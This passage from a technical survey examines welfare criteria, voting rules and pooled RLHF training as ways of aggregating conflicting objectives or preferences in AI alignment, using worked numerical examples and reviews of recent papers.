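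Cheng and colleagues also report better Pareto fronts than these methods, but the fronts plot average rewards. A model that alternated between X and Y would look better on such a plot than one that always gave Z, so these fronts can't show whether UC-MOA produces distributions of outcomes that score well under its utility functions.

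## Which welfare criteria can non-linear aggregation express?

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally maximise a single reward, so the easiest way to train on a welfare criterion would be to turn it into one. The reward must be scalar, meaning one number, and Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. Such a reward can rank all policies in the same order as the criterion only if some weighted sum of the objectives also ranks them in that order. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* for criteria that rank policies by their value vectors.

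The proof resembles that of Harsanyi's theorem. A policy's expected total reward is a linear function of its occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each situation. If the criterion depends only on value vectors, two policies with the same value vector have the same expected total reward. That reward is therefore a function of the value vector, and because it is linear in the occupancy measure, it is also linear in the values. Harsanyi's theorem covers finitely many outcomes and every lottery over them, whereas Skalse and Abate allow infinitely many possible courses of events and need only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

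They apply the theorem to four criteria and find that a single reward can reproduce each one only in special cases:

| Criterion | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian minimum | By the lowest value | One objective has the lowest value under every policy |
| Lexicographic priority | By the first objective, using later ones only to break ties | All objectives that vary rank policies in the same or exactly opposite order |
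| Threshold counting | By how many objectives reach their thresholds | No threshold separates any two policies |
| Constraint | By one objective until it reaches a threshold, then by another | Both objectives rank policies alike, or all policies are on the same side of the threshold |

The first row omits an exception. If one objective's value always equals twice the other's minus 1, either value can be the lower one, but both rise together, so the minimum ranks policies exactly as either objective does.

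The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, not just which policy comes first. In the running example, with responses A (10, 2), B (6, 5), C (2, 6) and D (5, 4.5), the egalitarian choice, (5.2, 5.2), maximises the weighted sum with a weight of 1/5 on helpfulness. But this sum gives C 5.2 and D only 4.6, although D's minimum is 4.5 and C's is 2. If training produced only C and D, the reward would favour the wrong one. Skalse and Abate argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly as well. They also show that every deterministic policy without memory is optimal under some reward, so asking only for the right optimum would make the question trivial. However, a developer would need to know the policy already to write down that reward.

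Rewarding each response by the lower of its two scores ranks policies by their average minimum. This isn't a function of the value vector, so the reward isn't a counterexample, even though it is an ordinary reward. In longer tasks, even this approach fails in general. Skalse and Abate prove that if each step's reward counts at least half as much as the previous step's, no Markovian reward can have totals that equal the logarithm of another reward's totals in every possible course of events. The same holds for the other standard functions that express risk aversion. Including past rewards in the state avoids this result.

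A developer can still train on a non-linear criterion without translating it into a fixed reward. If the welfare function is smooth, each training step can use a weighted sum of the objectives, where each weight is the rate at which welfare rises with that objective's value under the current policy. The weights therefore change during training. Under the Nash rule, for example, harmlessness counts five times as much as helpfulness at A but only 1.2 times as much at B.

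### Four tests for a criterion

A developer who gives up fixed weights can choose among many welfare criteria. Four of the conditions that characterize the power means help distinguish these criteria: Pareto monotonicity, impartiality (symmetry), a preference for transfers from higher to lower values (the Pigou–Dalton principle), and continuity.

In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Weng (2019) bases his definition of fairness on the first three. His version of the Pigou–Dalton principle is stricter than Cousins's because it requires a transfer to increase welfare, not merely avoid reducing it. The utilitarian sum and the egalitarian minimum both satisfy Cousins's version but not Weng's. The minimum fails Weng's because changing (1, 6, 9) to (1, 7, 8) leaves the lowest value at 1.

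The table applies the tests to the main families, assuming positive values and weights. "Ties" means that the criterion never ranks the two policies in the wrong order but sometimes ranks them as equal.

| Criterion | Pareto monotonicity | Impartiality | Preference for transfers | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | Yes | Yes | Ties | Yes |
| Power mean with a finite exponent below 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
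| Generalized Gini welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted product with unequal exponents | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian minimum | Ties | Yes | Ties | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lexicographic priority | Yes | No | No | No |
| Constraint | Ties | No | No | No |
| Threshold counting | Ties | Only with equal thresholds | No | No |

Passing all four tests isn't always an advantage, because a developer may have good reasons to treat helpfulness and harmlessness differently.

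### Generalized Gini welfare

Generalized Gini welfare sorts a policy's values from lowest to highest and then takes a weighted sum:

W(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here v₍₁₎ is the lowest value, v₍₂₎ the second lowest, and so on. The weights belong to positions in this order, so an objective's weight changes when its position does. John Weymark introduced the family in 1981. The welfare function approaches the egalitarian minimum as all the weights except w₁ shrink towards zero, and leximin as each weight becomes vastly larger than the next.

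With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the four responses in the running example score 4.67 for A, 5.33 for B, 3.33 for C and 4.67 for D. If the model can also mix responses, the best policy depends on the weight given to the lower value:

| Weight on the lower value | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 1/2 to 4/7 | A |
| 4/7 to 4/5 | B |
| 4/5 to 1 | (5.2, 5.2) |

As the exponent of a power mean falls, its optimum moves gradually along the front. The optimum of generalized Gini welfare instead jumps between three points as the weights change. It is therefore less sensitive to the exact weights, but a compromise such as the Nash choice, (6.33, 4.75), is never the only optimum. At a weight of exactly 4/7, every mixture of A and B ties for best.

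Generalized Gini welfare doesn't need a meaningful zero, because adding the same constant to every objective leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. The same shift can change the ranking under the Nash product. Generalized Gini welfare still requires the objectives to share a common scale, because sorting their values means comparing their levels.

When a weighted sum gives the largest weight to the worst-off party, the choice between two options can depend on a party whom the decision doesn't affect. This can happen with three or more parties. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, from worst-off to best-off, and two parties can have utilities of either (4, 8) or (5, 6.25). If a third party has 0 either way, the scores are 16 and 16.25, so the second option is better. If the third party has 10 either way, the scores are 38 and 37.5, so the first is better. Ranking the options by a power mean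 avoids this problem.

Weng tested the generalized Gini rule on a simulated road junction with eight lanes. A standard learning algorithm minimised the average waiting time over all lanes, and a modified version used the Gini rule instead. Over 20 runs, the modified version raised the average wait by 1.5%, from 420.72 to 427.05 time steps, but made waiting times much more equal across lanes.

### Weighted products

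A developer who thinks one objective matters more than the other can use a weighted product, v₁^a × v₂^(1−a), with a between 0 and 1. Economists call this Cobb–Douglas. It equals the Nash rule when a = 1/2. Like the Nash rule, it requires a meaningful zero but doesn't depend on the units of either objective.

In the running example, B is the best policy for any a between 3/13 and 9/19, or about 0.23 to 0.47. At higher values, mixtures of A and B are best until a reaches 15/19, when A becomes best. At lower values, mixtures of B and C are best, including (5.2, 5.2) at a = 1/5. Unlike a weighted sum, the weighted product selects (5.2, 5.2) without ties, and raising a to 0.21 moves the best policy only to about (5.46, 5.13).

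With unequal exponents, moving value from the higher objective to the lower one can reduce welfare. When a = 0.8, for example, moving a little value from helpfulness to harmlessness at (5, 4) has this effect. A developer may want this when the objectives are qualities, but when they represent people, it needs a justification such as group size.

### Priorities, constraints and thresholds

Lexicographic priority appeals to developers who think that no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm. If harmlessness comes first, C is the best policy in the running example. The second objective matters only when two policies tie on the first, which almost never happens with real-valued scores. A gain of 0.001 in harmlessness would therefore justify any loss of helpfulness.

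A constraint limits this priority. Suppose policies with harmlessness below 4 rank by harmlessness, while policies at or above 4 beat them and rank by helpfulness. The order of the four responses is then B, D, C, A, and the best mixture is (7.33, 4). But a mixture of A and B at (7.35, 3.99) ranks below C, at (2, 6), so a tiny error in measuring harmlessness can move a policy from near the top to near the bottom. The criterion also ignores any further harmlessness once policies meet the constraint, so it treats B as equal to the even mixture of A and C at (6, 4), although B dominates that mixture. Using harmlessness to break ties would fix this.

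Threshold counting has a more serious version of the same problem. With a threshold of 4 on each objective, B and D both meet two thresholds, so they tie even though B dominates D. The criterion also ranks D above A and C, which are Pareto optimal but each meet only one threshold. It never ranks a policy above one that dominates it, because the dominating policy meets every threshold the other meets. Still, a developer who maximises the count could end up with D and have no reason to look further.

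When each objective is a different person's welfare, counting the people who reach a threshold can reward taking from the worst off. With a threshold of 5, moving from (4, 4) to (6, 2) raises the count from zero to one. Governments face a similar incentive if they judge their policies by the number of people below a poverty line, because the cheapest way to reduce that number is to help people just below the line.

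### Is generalized Gini welfare within reach of weighted sums?

Methods that train a set of policies often look for a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weighted sum of the objectives. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) claims that this set always contains a policy that maximises generalized Gini welfare. If so, a developer could use this non-linear criterion without searching the rest of the Pareto front.

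The argument relies on generalized Gini welfare being the smallest of several weighted sums, one for each way of assigning the weights to the objectives. With two objectives and weights of 5/6 and 1/6, it is the smaller of 5/6 v₁ + 1/6 v₂ and 1/6 v₁ + 5/6 v₂. The published proof finds a best policy for one assignment and concludes that, since this works for every assignment, some policy is best for the minimum. That doesn't follow, as the running example shows. A is best for one assignment and C for the other, but the best policy for generalized Gini welfare has values (5.2, 5.2).

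The conclusion still holds if the coverage set includes mixtures. By the minimax theorem, the best policy then maximises a weighted sum with weights between the two assignments, in this case 1/5 and 4/5. Without random policies, the conclusion can fail. If we leave out D and change B to (6, 3.5), B has the highest generalized Gini welfare of the three responses, but it does not maximise any weighted sum.

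Siddique and colleagues also say that memory makes policies fairer. In their example, as in Peng and colleagues', past rewards change which of two options is better. But a policy that always takes the better option in that situation doesn't need memory. The example shows only that a learning algorithm can choose badly if it ignores past rewards.

Three methods build on Envelope, an algorithm that trains a single network to maximise a weighted sum for whatever weights the user enters. The first replaces the weighted sum with generalized Gini welfare. The second also adds the rewards earned so far to the state, and the third also chooses actions at random. The tests used a simulation of sea otters and abalone, a grid world with gold, gems and stones, and an online shop advertising seven products. The three methods had the highest generalized Gini welfare in every test, which is unsurprising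 because only they were trained to maximise it.

A better test is whether fairness reduced the range of good trade-offs. The table gives the hypervolume for each method, including GPI and PCN, two other methods for training sets of policies. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of value vectors a method's policies dominate, and its units differ between columns.

| Method | Otters and abalone | Grid world | Advertising |
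|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 | 11.69 | 10.17 |
| GPI | 2.82 | 7.33 | 10.44 |
| Envelope | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Generalized Gini | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| Generalized Gini with memory | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| Generalized Gini with memory and randomness | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Training for fairness didn't noticeably narrow the range. The third method has a large lead in the grid world, but the differences in advertising are much smaller than the reported margins of error. These results come from five random seeds.

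Unlike Envelope, the methods don't let users express which objective they care about most. Their criterion is impartial, so users can express only how much they dislike inequality. Siddique and colleagues test preferences of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) as if they expressed different priorities, but their definition sorts the weights from highest to lowest, so both pairs describe the same welfare function.

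### Lorenz dominance

Developers who want fairness but can't agree on a welfare function can use Lorenz dominance, a stricter test than Pareto dominance that still leaves several policies to choose from. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, apply it to reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

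1. Sort each policy's values from lowest to highest.
2. Replace them with running totals: the lowest value, the sum of the two lowest, and so on up to the sum of all values. This list is the Lorenz vector.
3. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's.

In the running example, the Lorenz vectors (minimum, total) are (2, 12) for A, (5, 11) for B, (2, 8) for C and (4.5, 9.5) for D. B Lorenz-dominates C and D. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the higher total and B the higher minimum. If policies can be mixed, the undominated ones run along the Pareto front from A to B, then to the point (5.2, 5.2). Lorenz dominance rules out the rest of the front, from (5.2, 5.2) to C, because both the minimum and the total fall along that stretch.

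Lorenz dominance is closely related to generalized Gini welfare. For two objectives with a weight of w on the lower value,

w × low + (1 − w) × high = (2w − 1) × low + (1 − w) × (low + high)

Both multipliers on the right are positive when w is between 1/2 and 1. A policy that Lorenz-dominates another therefore has higher generalized Gini welfare for every permitted w. The converse also holds, and similar algebra works for any number of objectives. Every criterion that passes the first three tests, including the Nash product and leximin, ranks a Lorenz-dominating policy above the one it dominates. Developers who accept those tests can discard Lorenz-dominated policies before choosing a criterion.

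The test still allows very unequal policies. Michailidis and colleagues point out that (3, 4) doesn't Lorenz-dominate (8, 0), because (8, 0) has a higher total. The test also relies on a common scale and on impartiality between objectives. A developer who cares much more about harmlessness than helpfulness might reasonably choose C, which the test rules out.

Michailidis and colleagues let developers relax the test with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. They compare policies on λ times the sorted values plus (1 − λ) times the Lorenz vector. At λ = 0 this is ordinary Lorenz dominance, and raising λ never removes more policies. For example, (5, 6) dominates (3, 7) only if λ is at most 1/2. Even λ = 1 can remove policies that Pareto dominance keeps, although they describe λ as interpolating between Lorenz and Pareto dominance. At that setting (4, 2) still dominates (1, 3), because the test sorts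 the values first.

Lorenz Conditioned Networks adapts PCN, which trains a network to imitate the best plans found so far. PCN retains plans that are close to the Pareto front, whereas the new method retains those close to the Lorenz front. The test problem was to plan a new public transport line in Xi'an and in Amsterdam. Each city was divided by house price into two to ten groups, and each group's reward was the share of its travel demand that the line would meet.

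In Xi'an, the new method scored higher than PCN on a measure that multiplies total reward by 1 minus the Gini index of inequality, whatever the number of groups. With more than four groups, it also had a higher hypervolume, although hypervolume doesn't reward fairness. This is probably because the new method tries to learn fewer policies and so can learn them better. It ended with fewer than ten policies throughout, whereas PCN ended with fewer than ten for up to three groups but more than 60 for ten groups. GPI did much worse than both, but it had only 30,000 training steps, compared with over 200,000 in its original tests on larger problems.

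Two of the lines planned for three groups illustrate the effect of λ. The line for λ = 0 gave the groups rewards of 52, 61 and 47, in units of 0.0001, and the line for λ = 1 gave them 33, 63 and 50. The first line has both a higher minimum and a higher total, so it Lorenz-dominates the second. But the second gives its best-off group a slightly higher reward, which is enough for it to be retained when λ = 1.

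### Criteria that need more than a value vector

Every criterion so far treats two policies with the same value vector as equally good. Economists call this "welfarism" when the values are people's utilities. Several common ideas about fairness conflict with it, so neither linear nor non-linear aggregation can express them.

Rights often concern what people could do rather than what happens to them. Suppose an assistant has a stop button that nobody ever presses. Removing it leaves every reward unchanged, but users may have a right to it. Skalse and Abate call requirements of this kind "modal tasks". Their example is an agent that must always be able to return to where it started, even if it never does. They prove that in any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly for such a task. To write that reward, a developer would have to work out which situations allow a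 return. Except in trivial cases, no ordinary reward works in all environments.

Desert depends on what people have done. If the first party did most of the work on a project, (10, 5) may be fairer than (5, 10), but an impartial criterion has to rank them equally. Unequal weights could reflect the difference in effort, but that information has to come from outside the value vector.

The fairness of a procedure can also matter apart from its results. One policy might toss a coin to decide which of two people to help first. Another might favour whoever has the more familiar surname, and happen to put each person first equally often. Both policies could have the same value vector, but only the first treats the two people's claims alike.

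Envy-freeness requires that nobody would prefer what somebody else received. Suppose two researchers share an assistant's time and each values their own hours at 5. The first envies the second if she would value his hours at 7, but not if she would value them at 3. The value vector is (5, 5) in both cases because it lists only how people value their own shares, so no function of that vector can express envy-freeness. Policies that give everybody the same answers are all envy-free, so the criterion doesn't help choose between them.

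### Voting on policies

Voting rules discard information that welfare functions use, because they count only how each party ranks the options. This is an advantage when nobody can put the parties' rewards on a common scale. Ranking every policy separately would be impractical, so Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, measure a policy's rank by volume. They treat all policies as points in the set of occupancy measures and ask what fraction of that set a party considers no better than the chosen policy. Multiplying a party's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change this fraction. They use it in several rules:

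- Borda count chooses the policy with the highest sum of fractions.
- Approval voting sets a bar, such as 90%, and chooses the policy that clears it for the most parties.
- Max-quantile fairness makes the lowest fraction as high as possible.
- The proportional veto core gives each group of parties a veto in proportion to its size. For example, 60% of the parties can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% or so of policies to it.

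In the running example without D, B is better than 50% of policies for the first party and 75% for the second. Borda count selects B. Max-quantile fairness selects about (6.42, 4.68), which is better than 60% of policies for both parties. If each party approves only policies that are better than 90% of policies, none is approved by both, and many tie with one approval each. In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues break such ties by choosing the policy with the highest total, which here is A. Setting the approval threshold too high can therefore lead to the same choice as the utilitarian rule.

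However many parties there are, some policy is provably better for every party than at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. One such policy is the one whose occupancy measure is the average over the whole set of occupancy measures, although it ignores everyone's preferences and better ones usually exist. Finding the fairest policy by this standard is computationally feasible if a program can estimate volumes. Under approval voting, finding the winning policy is NP-hard when each party approves only policies that it ranks above a fixed fraction of all policies and that fraction is greater than 7/8.

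Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can check one of five warehouses at a time. Each party cares about certain warehouses, and a random factor makes some parties' penalties for accidents much larger than others'. The results use rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each party. A lower Gini index means less inequality:

| Rule | Gini index, 5 parties | Nash welfare, 5 parties | Gini index, 10 parties | Nash welfare, 10 parties |
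|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, 90% bar | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules did badly because they used the original rewards, whose scales are arbitrary. The experiment is good evidence that welfare functions are unreliable when reward scales are arbitrary, but not that voting is better when the scales are comparable. Maximising Nash welfare directly would by definition have matched or beaten every rule in the Nash columns.

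Measuring rank by volume is also a problem for language models because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose we add a reworded copy of A with the same rewards, (10, 2). The attainable value vectors stay the same, but policies close to A now fill more of the volume. B becomes better than only 25% of policies for the first party and 94% for the second, and the max-quantile choice moves from (6.42, 4.68) to about (7.43, 3.93). The second party does worse only because the model has another way to word A, which that party dislikes. Rules that compare policies in pairs, such as the von Neumann winner, don't measure volume, so they avoid this particular problem.

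Rankings also can't show how strong each party's preferences are. If the second party's rewards shrank until it barely cared which response the model gave, every rule in the list would still choose the same policy.

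## What welfare criterion does training on pooled feedback follow?

In ordinary RLHF, developers put everyone's comparisons into one data set, fit a single reward model to it and train the policy on that reward. Fitting the reward model combines people's conflicting preferences, so pooled training follows an aggregation rule even though most developers never explicitly choose among the criteria described so far. Under simple conditions, the rule is the Borda count, a voting method.

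### A compromise that pooled comparisons can't identify

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with two halves of a population and three responses. Call the responses L, M and R. The last row of the table adds a policy that tosses a fair coin between L and R, and scores it on its averages:

| Policy | First half | Second half | Sum | Product | Minimum |
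|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between L and R | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the first half chooses L over M about 62% of the time, and someone in the second half does so about 38% of the time. Pooling the two halves gives 50% for this pair and for the other two. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives all three responses the same reward. With a KL penalty, training then leaves the model the same as its reference model. Without one, which response it gives depends on chance.

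A utilitarian has no objection, because every policy has a sum of 1. The Nash and egalitarian rules rank M above both L and R. A developer who recorded which half each comparison came from could fit a separate reward model for each half and find M, as Zhong and colleagues propose. But the coin toss has the same averages as M, so even these rules rank the two equally unless the developer applies them to each outcome.

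No policy in this example dominates another, but that depends on M's value. Suppose people always choose the response they prefer, and M is worth 0.99 to everyone. Half of them still choose L over M, and half choose M over R, so the pooled comparisons are the same as before, but M now dominates the coin toss. If M were worth only 0.01 to everyone, the comparisons would still be the same, but the coin toss would dominate M. The only policies that are Pareto optimal in both cases are always giving L and always giving R. A developer with only the pooled comparisons could therefore guarantee Pareto optimality only by choosing one of these two policies, which would leave half of the population with nothing.

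### Pooled training and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. A candidate's score is therefore proportional to how often it beats a randomly chosen rival.

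Suppose that the data contain every pair of responses equally often and that the model can give each response any reward. Let P(y beats z) be the share of people's choices that favour y over z, and let σ(x) stand for the Bradley–Terry probability for a reward difference of x. At the best fit, a small change in any response's reward r(y) leaves the fit no better. This condition works out as

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y beats z)

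for every response y. The fitted model thus predicts each response's average win rate correctly, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Since the left side rises with r(y), a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher reward.

In the running example, with responses A (10, 2), B (6, 5), C (2, 6) and D (5, 4.5), suppose that the scores are the utilities of two equally large groups:

| Response | Average utility | Average win rate | Rivals it beats by majority |
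|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 52% | 3 |
| B | 5.5 | 60% | 2 |
| D | 4.75 | 45% | 1 |
| C | 4 | 43% | 0 |

Pooled training gives B the highest reward, although A has the highest average utility. The first group prefers A to B by 4 points and chooses A 98% of the time. The second prefers B by 3 points and chooses B 95% of the time. These choices almost cancel out, and B does much better than A against C and D.

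If the data contained only A and B, A would win 51.5% of the comparisons and get the higher reward. Adding C and D reverses their order, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The responses included in the data set therefore partly determine which ones get higher rewards. Including many rewordings of one response can have a similar effect, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites recent work that corrects for near-duplicates by reweighting the comparisons.

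Pooled training sums over people, as utilitarianism does, but it adds up win rates instead of utilities. A person's win rate for a response is the average probability that they would choose it over another response in the data. People who provide more comparisons count for more. The rule gives no extra weight to the worst off, and it can rank responses differently from the utilitarian sum.

### When everyone prefers the same response

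Under the same two conditions, pooled training preserves unanimous preferences between single responses. If everyone prefers y to z, each person is more likely to choose y over any third response than to choose z over it. So y has the higher win rate and gets the higher reward.

This can fail if some pairs never appear in the data. Suppose that three people rank four responses, from best to worst, as follows:

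- P, Q, S, T
- S, T, P, Q
- T, P, Q, S

All three people prefer P to Q, but suppose the data compare only Q with S, S with T, and T with P. Two of the three choose Q over S, two choose S over T, and two choose T over P. Each two-to-one majority makes the reward difference ln 2, or about 0.69, so Q's reward is about 2.08 above P's. The model therefore predicts that people would choose Q over P 89% of the time, although none of the three would.

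Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that pooled training can violate unanimity even with everyone's complete ranking, if the reward has to be linear. A linear reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. With invented features, the three could be:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
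|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |

Each near-copy has 0.01 less detail, and the copy of Short also has 0.005 more warmth. Suppose that 60% of people like detail and care four times as much about warmth as about detail, while the other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Then everyone prefers the copy of Short to Short, the 60% because the extra warmth matters more to them than the lost detail, and the 40% because it has less detail.

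Comparisons between long, medium and short responses all split 60 to 40. The best fit therefore spaces their rewards evenly, which it can do with detail alone, so it gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth almost none. The copy of Short has less detail than Short, so it gets a lower reward, although everyone prefers the copy. The fit also fails to reproduce the ranking that the 60% share, although a linear reward could represent it. Ge and colleagues show that the same problem affects a broad class of convex loss functions, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another of these doesn't help.

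The theorem shows that such violations can occur, but it doesn't show that they are common or do much harm. In this example, the two responses are nearly identical. The assumption of fixed features is also restrictive, because developers usually train the whole reward model, including the features. A large network can probably match the win rates of the responses in its data, but it still has to score new responses by the features they share with old ones, and it could make similar errors on those new responses.

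Ge and colleagues also describe a linear rule that avoids the problem. It ranks responses from the top down. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there and chooses the one that beats the most rivals by majority. It never places a response above one that everybody prefers to it. To apply the rule, a developer has to know which preferences are unanimous, which is hard to establish when people answer inconsistently. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that reduces, but does not eliminate, violations of unanimity and majority preference compared with linear Bradley–Terry training.

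### Strong preferences count for too little

Aouad and colleagues, whose target is average utility, illustrate a more serious error with two responses. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the first response by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer the second by 10 units. The second response has the higher average utility, by 2.3 units. But the 70% choose the first response 73% of the time, and the 30% almost never do, so the first response wins about 51% of pooled comparisons and gets the higher reward. The first response would still win if the 30% preferred the second by 1,000 units.

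The difference between a strong preference and an even stronger one barely shows up in choice data, because a choice probability can't exceed 100%. A preference of 3 units already produces the same choice 95% of the time. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for linear utilities and normally distributed features, pooled training finds a weighted average of people's utility functions. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, which is highest for people who are nearly indifferent.

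As a person's preferences get stronger, their weight in pooled training falls only in inverse proportion to that strength, so their total influence levels off instead of disappearing. The paper's conclusion that pooled training ignores people with extremely strong preferences is therefore overstated. In the example, each member of the 30% has about twice as much influence on the pooled result as each member of the 70%. Maximizing average utility would require ten times as much.

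The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, fits a reward function by minimizing the number of wrong predictions. A prediction is wrong if the person chose the response with the lower reward, and every wrong prediction counts equally, however large the difference in rewards. The best reward function is then the one that agrees best with the majority on each pair. This gives the same ranking as average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that any deviation is as common as its opposite.

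Two equally large groups always meet this condition, because their utilities lie equally far from the average on opposite sides. In the running example, A beats all three rivals by majority, B beats two, D beats one and C beats none, so majority vote ranks them in order of average utility. But A's majority over B is only 51.5%, and its lead would exceed twice its standard error only after about 4,600 comparisons of that pair. The 70–30 example isn't symmetric, and the majority favours the worse response, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as ordinary training.

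Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions each. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. With 200,000 training comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average utility functions from about 63° under ordinary pooling to 41°. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with true average utility fell from 12% or 13% to 8%. The gain is substantial, even though the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry condition. But ordinary pooling was already right on most pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's estimates may understate how much real people disagree.

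### Following a random rater

According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), training on pooled feedback can give every person the same expected welfare as picking one rater at random for each prompt and choosing as that person would. This result holds when the model chooses between two responses to each prompt with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for its learned reward, utilities are linear in fixed features, and prompts have the same distribution in training and in use.

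In the 70–30 example, this model gives the first response about 51% of the time, which is worse than always giving the second response but only slightly worse than a coin toss. If the developer then optimises the learned reward hard, the result is much worse, because the first response has the higher reward and the model gives it almost every time.

A policy that follows a random rater can be Pareto dominated when people care about different prompts. Suppose that two equally large groups always want opposite responses to two equally common prompts. The first group gets 10 if it gets its way on prompt 1 and 1 if it gets its way on prompt 2. For the second group, these values are reversed. If raters always choose what they prefer, they split evenly on both prompts, so each group gets its way half the time and averages 2.75. If each group instead decided the prompt that matters more to it, both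 would average 5. Pooled comparisons can't reveal this improvement because they show the same even split on both prompts.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculate how total welfare would change if training gave slightly more weight to one person's answer to one comparison. They prove that after ordinary RLHF these effects average to zero over the training data. If the weights maximise total welfare, each effect must be zero. In the 70–30 example, more weight on the 30% would raise total welfare and more weight on the 70% would lower it, and the two effects cancel on average.

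The averaging result holds for any training method whose outcome varies smoothly with the weights, so it doesn't distinguish between such methods. Multiplying every answer's weight by the same factor doesn't change the outcome, so the effects of the individual increases must cancel. The condition for maximum welfare is more useful. If giving some group's answers more weight would raise total welfare, the current weights aren't the best ones. But a developer needs to know people's utilities to check this.

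### How much average utility can pooling lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, which is the highest average utility that any available policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy achieves half the average utility that was possible.

The worst case depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1, and that a person chooses y over z with probability σ(s × (u(y) − u(z))), where a higher s means more consistent choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

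(s/2) × (eˢ + 1) / (eˢ − 1)

for every population, however many people take part.

| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | More than 99.99% | 5.00 |

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) derive the number in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. A response's margin over another is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. When the gap in utility is tiny, the margin is about s/2 per unit of utility. For a gap of 1, it is only (eˢ − 1) / (eˢ + 1) per unit. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the formula, so distortion measures how much more small preferences can count, per unit of utility, than large ones. More consistent answers increase distortion because they carry less information about the strength of a preference.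 Someone who picks y 60% of the time probably cares less than someone who picks it 90% of the time, but if both always picked y, their answers wouldn't show who cared more.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It looks for a von Neumann winner, a policy that no other available policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. Ordinary RLHF has a much worse guarantee, because its distortion can grow exponentially with s. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, disputes the pessimistic reading of that result and calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". It analyses a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, and focuses on the mismatch between the responses people compared and those the model produced before RLHF. A worst case that depends on such a mismatch is weak evidence about how RLHF performs when a developer collects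 comparisons of the model's own responses.

More data of the same kind can't remove the limit. A 51% majority for the first response could come from the 70–30 population, where average utility strongly favours the second, or from a population in which everybody slightly prefers the first. Asking each person twice would help to distinguish the two populations. If each person's two answers are independent, they would match about 72% of the time in the 70–30 population and about 50% of the time in the other. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions are enough. It mentions a data set from January 2024 in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

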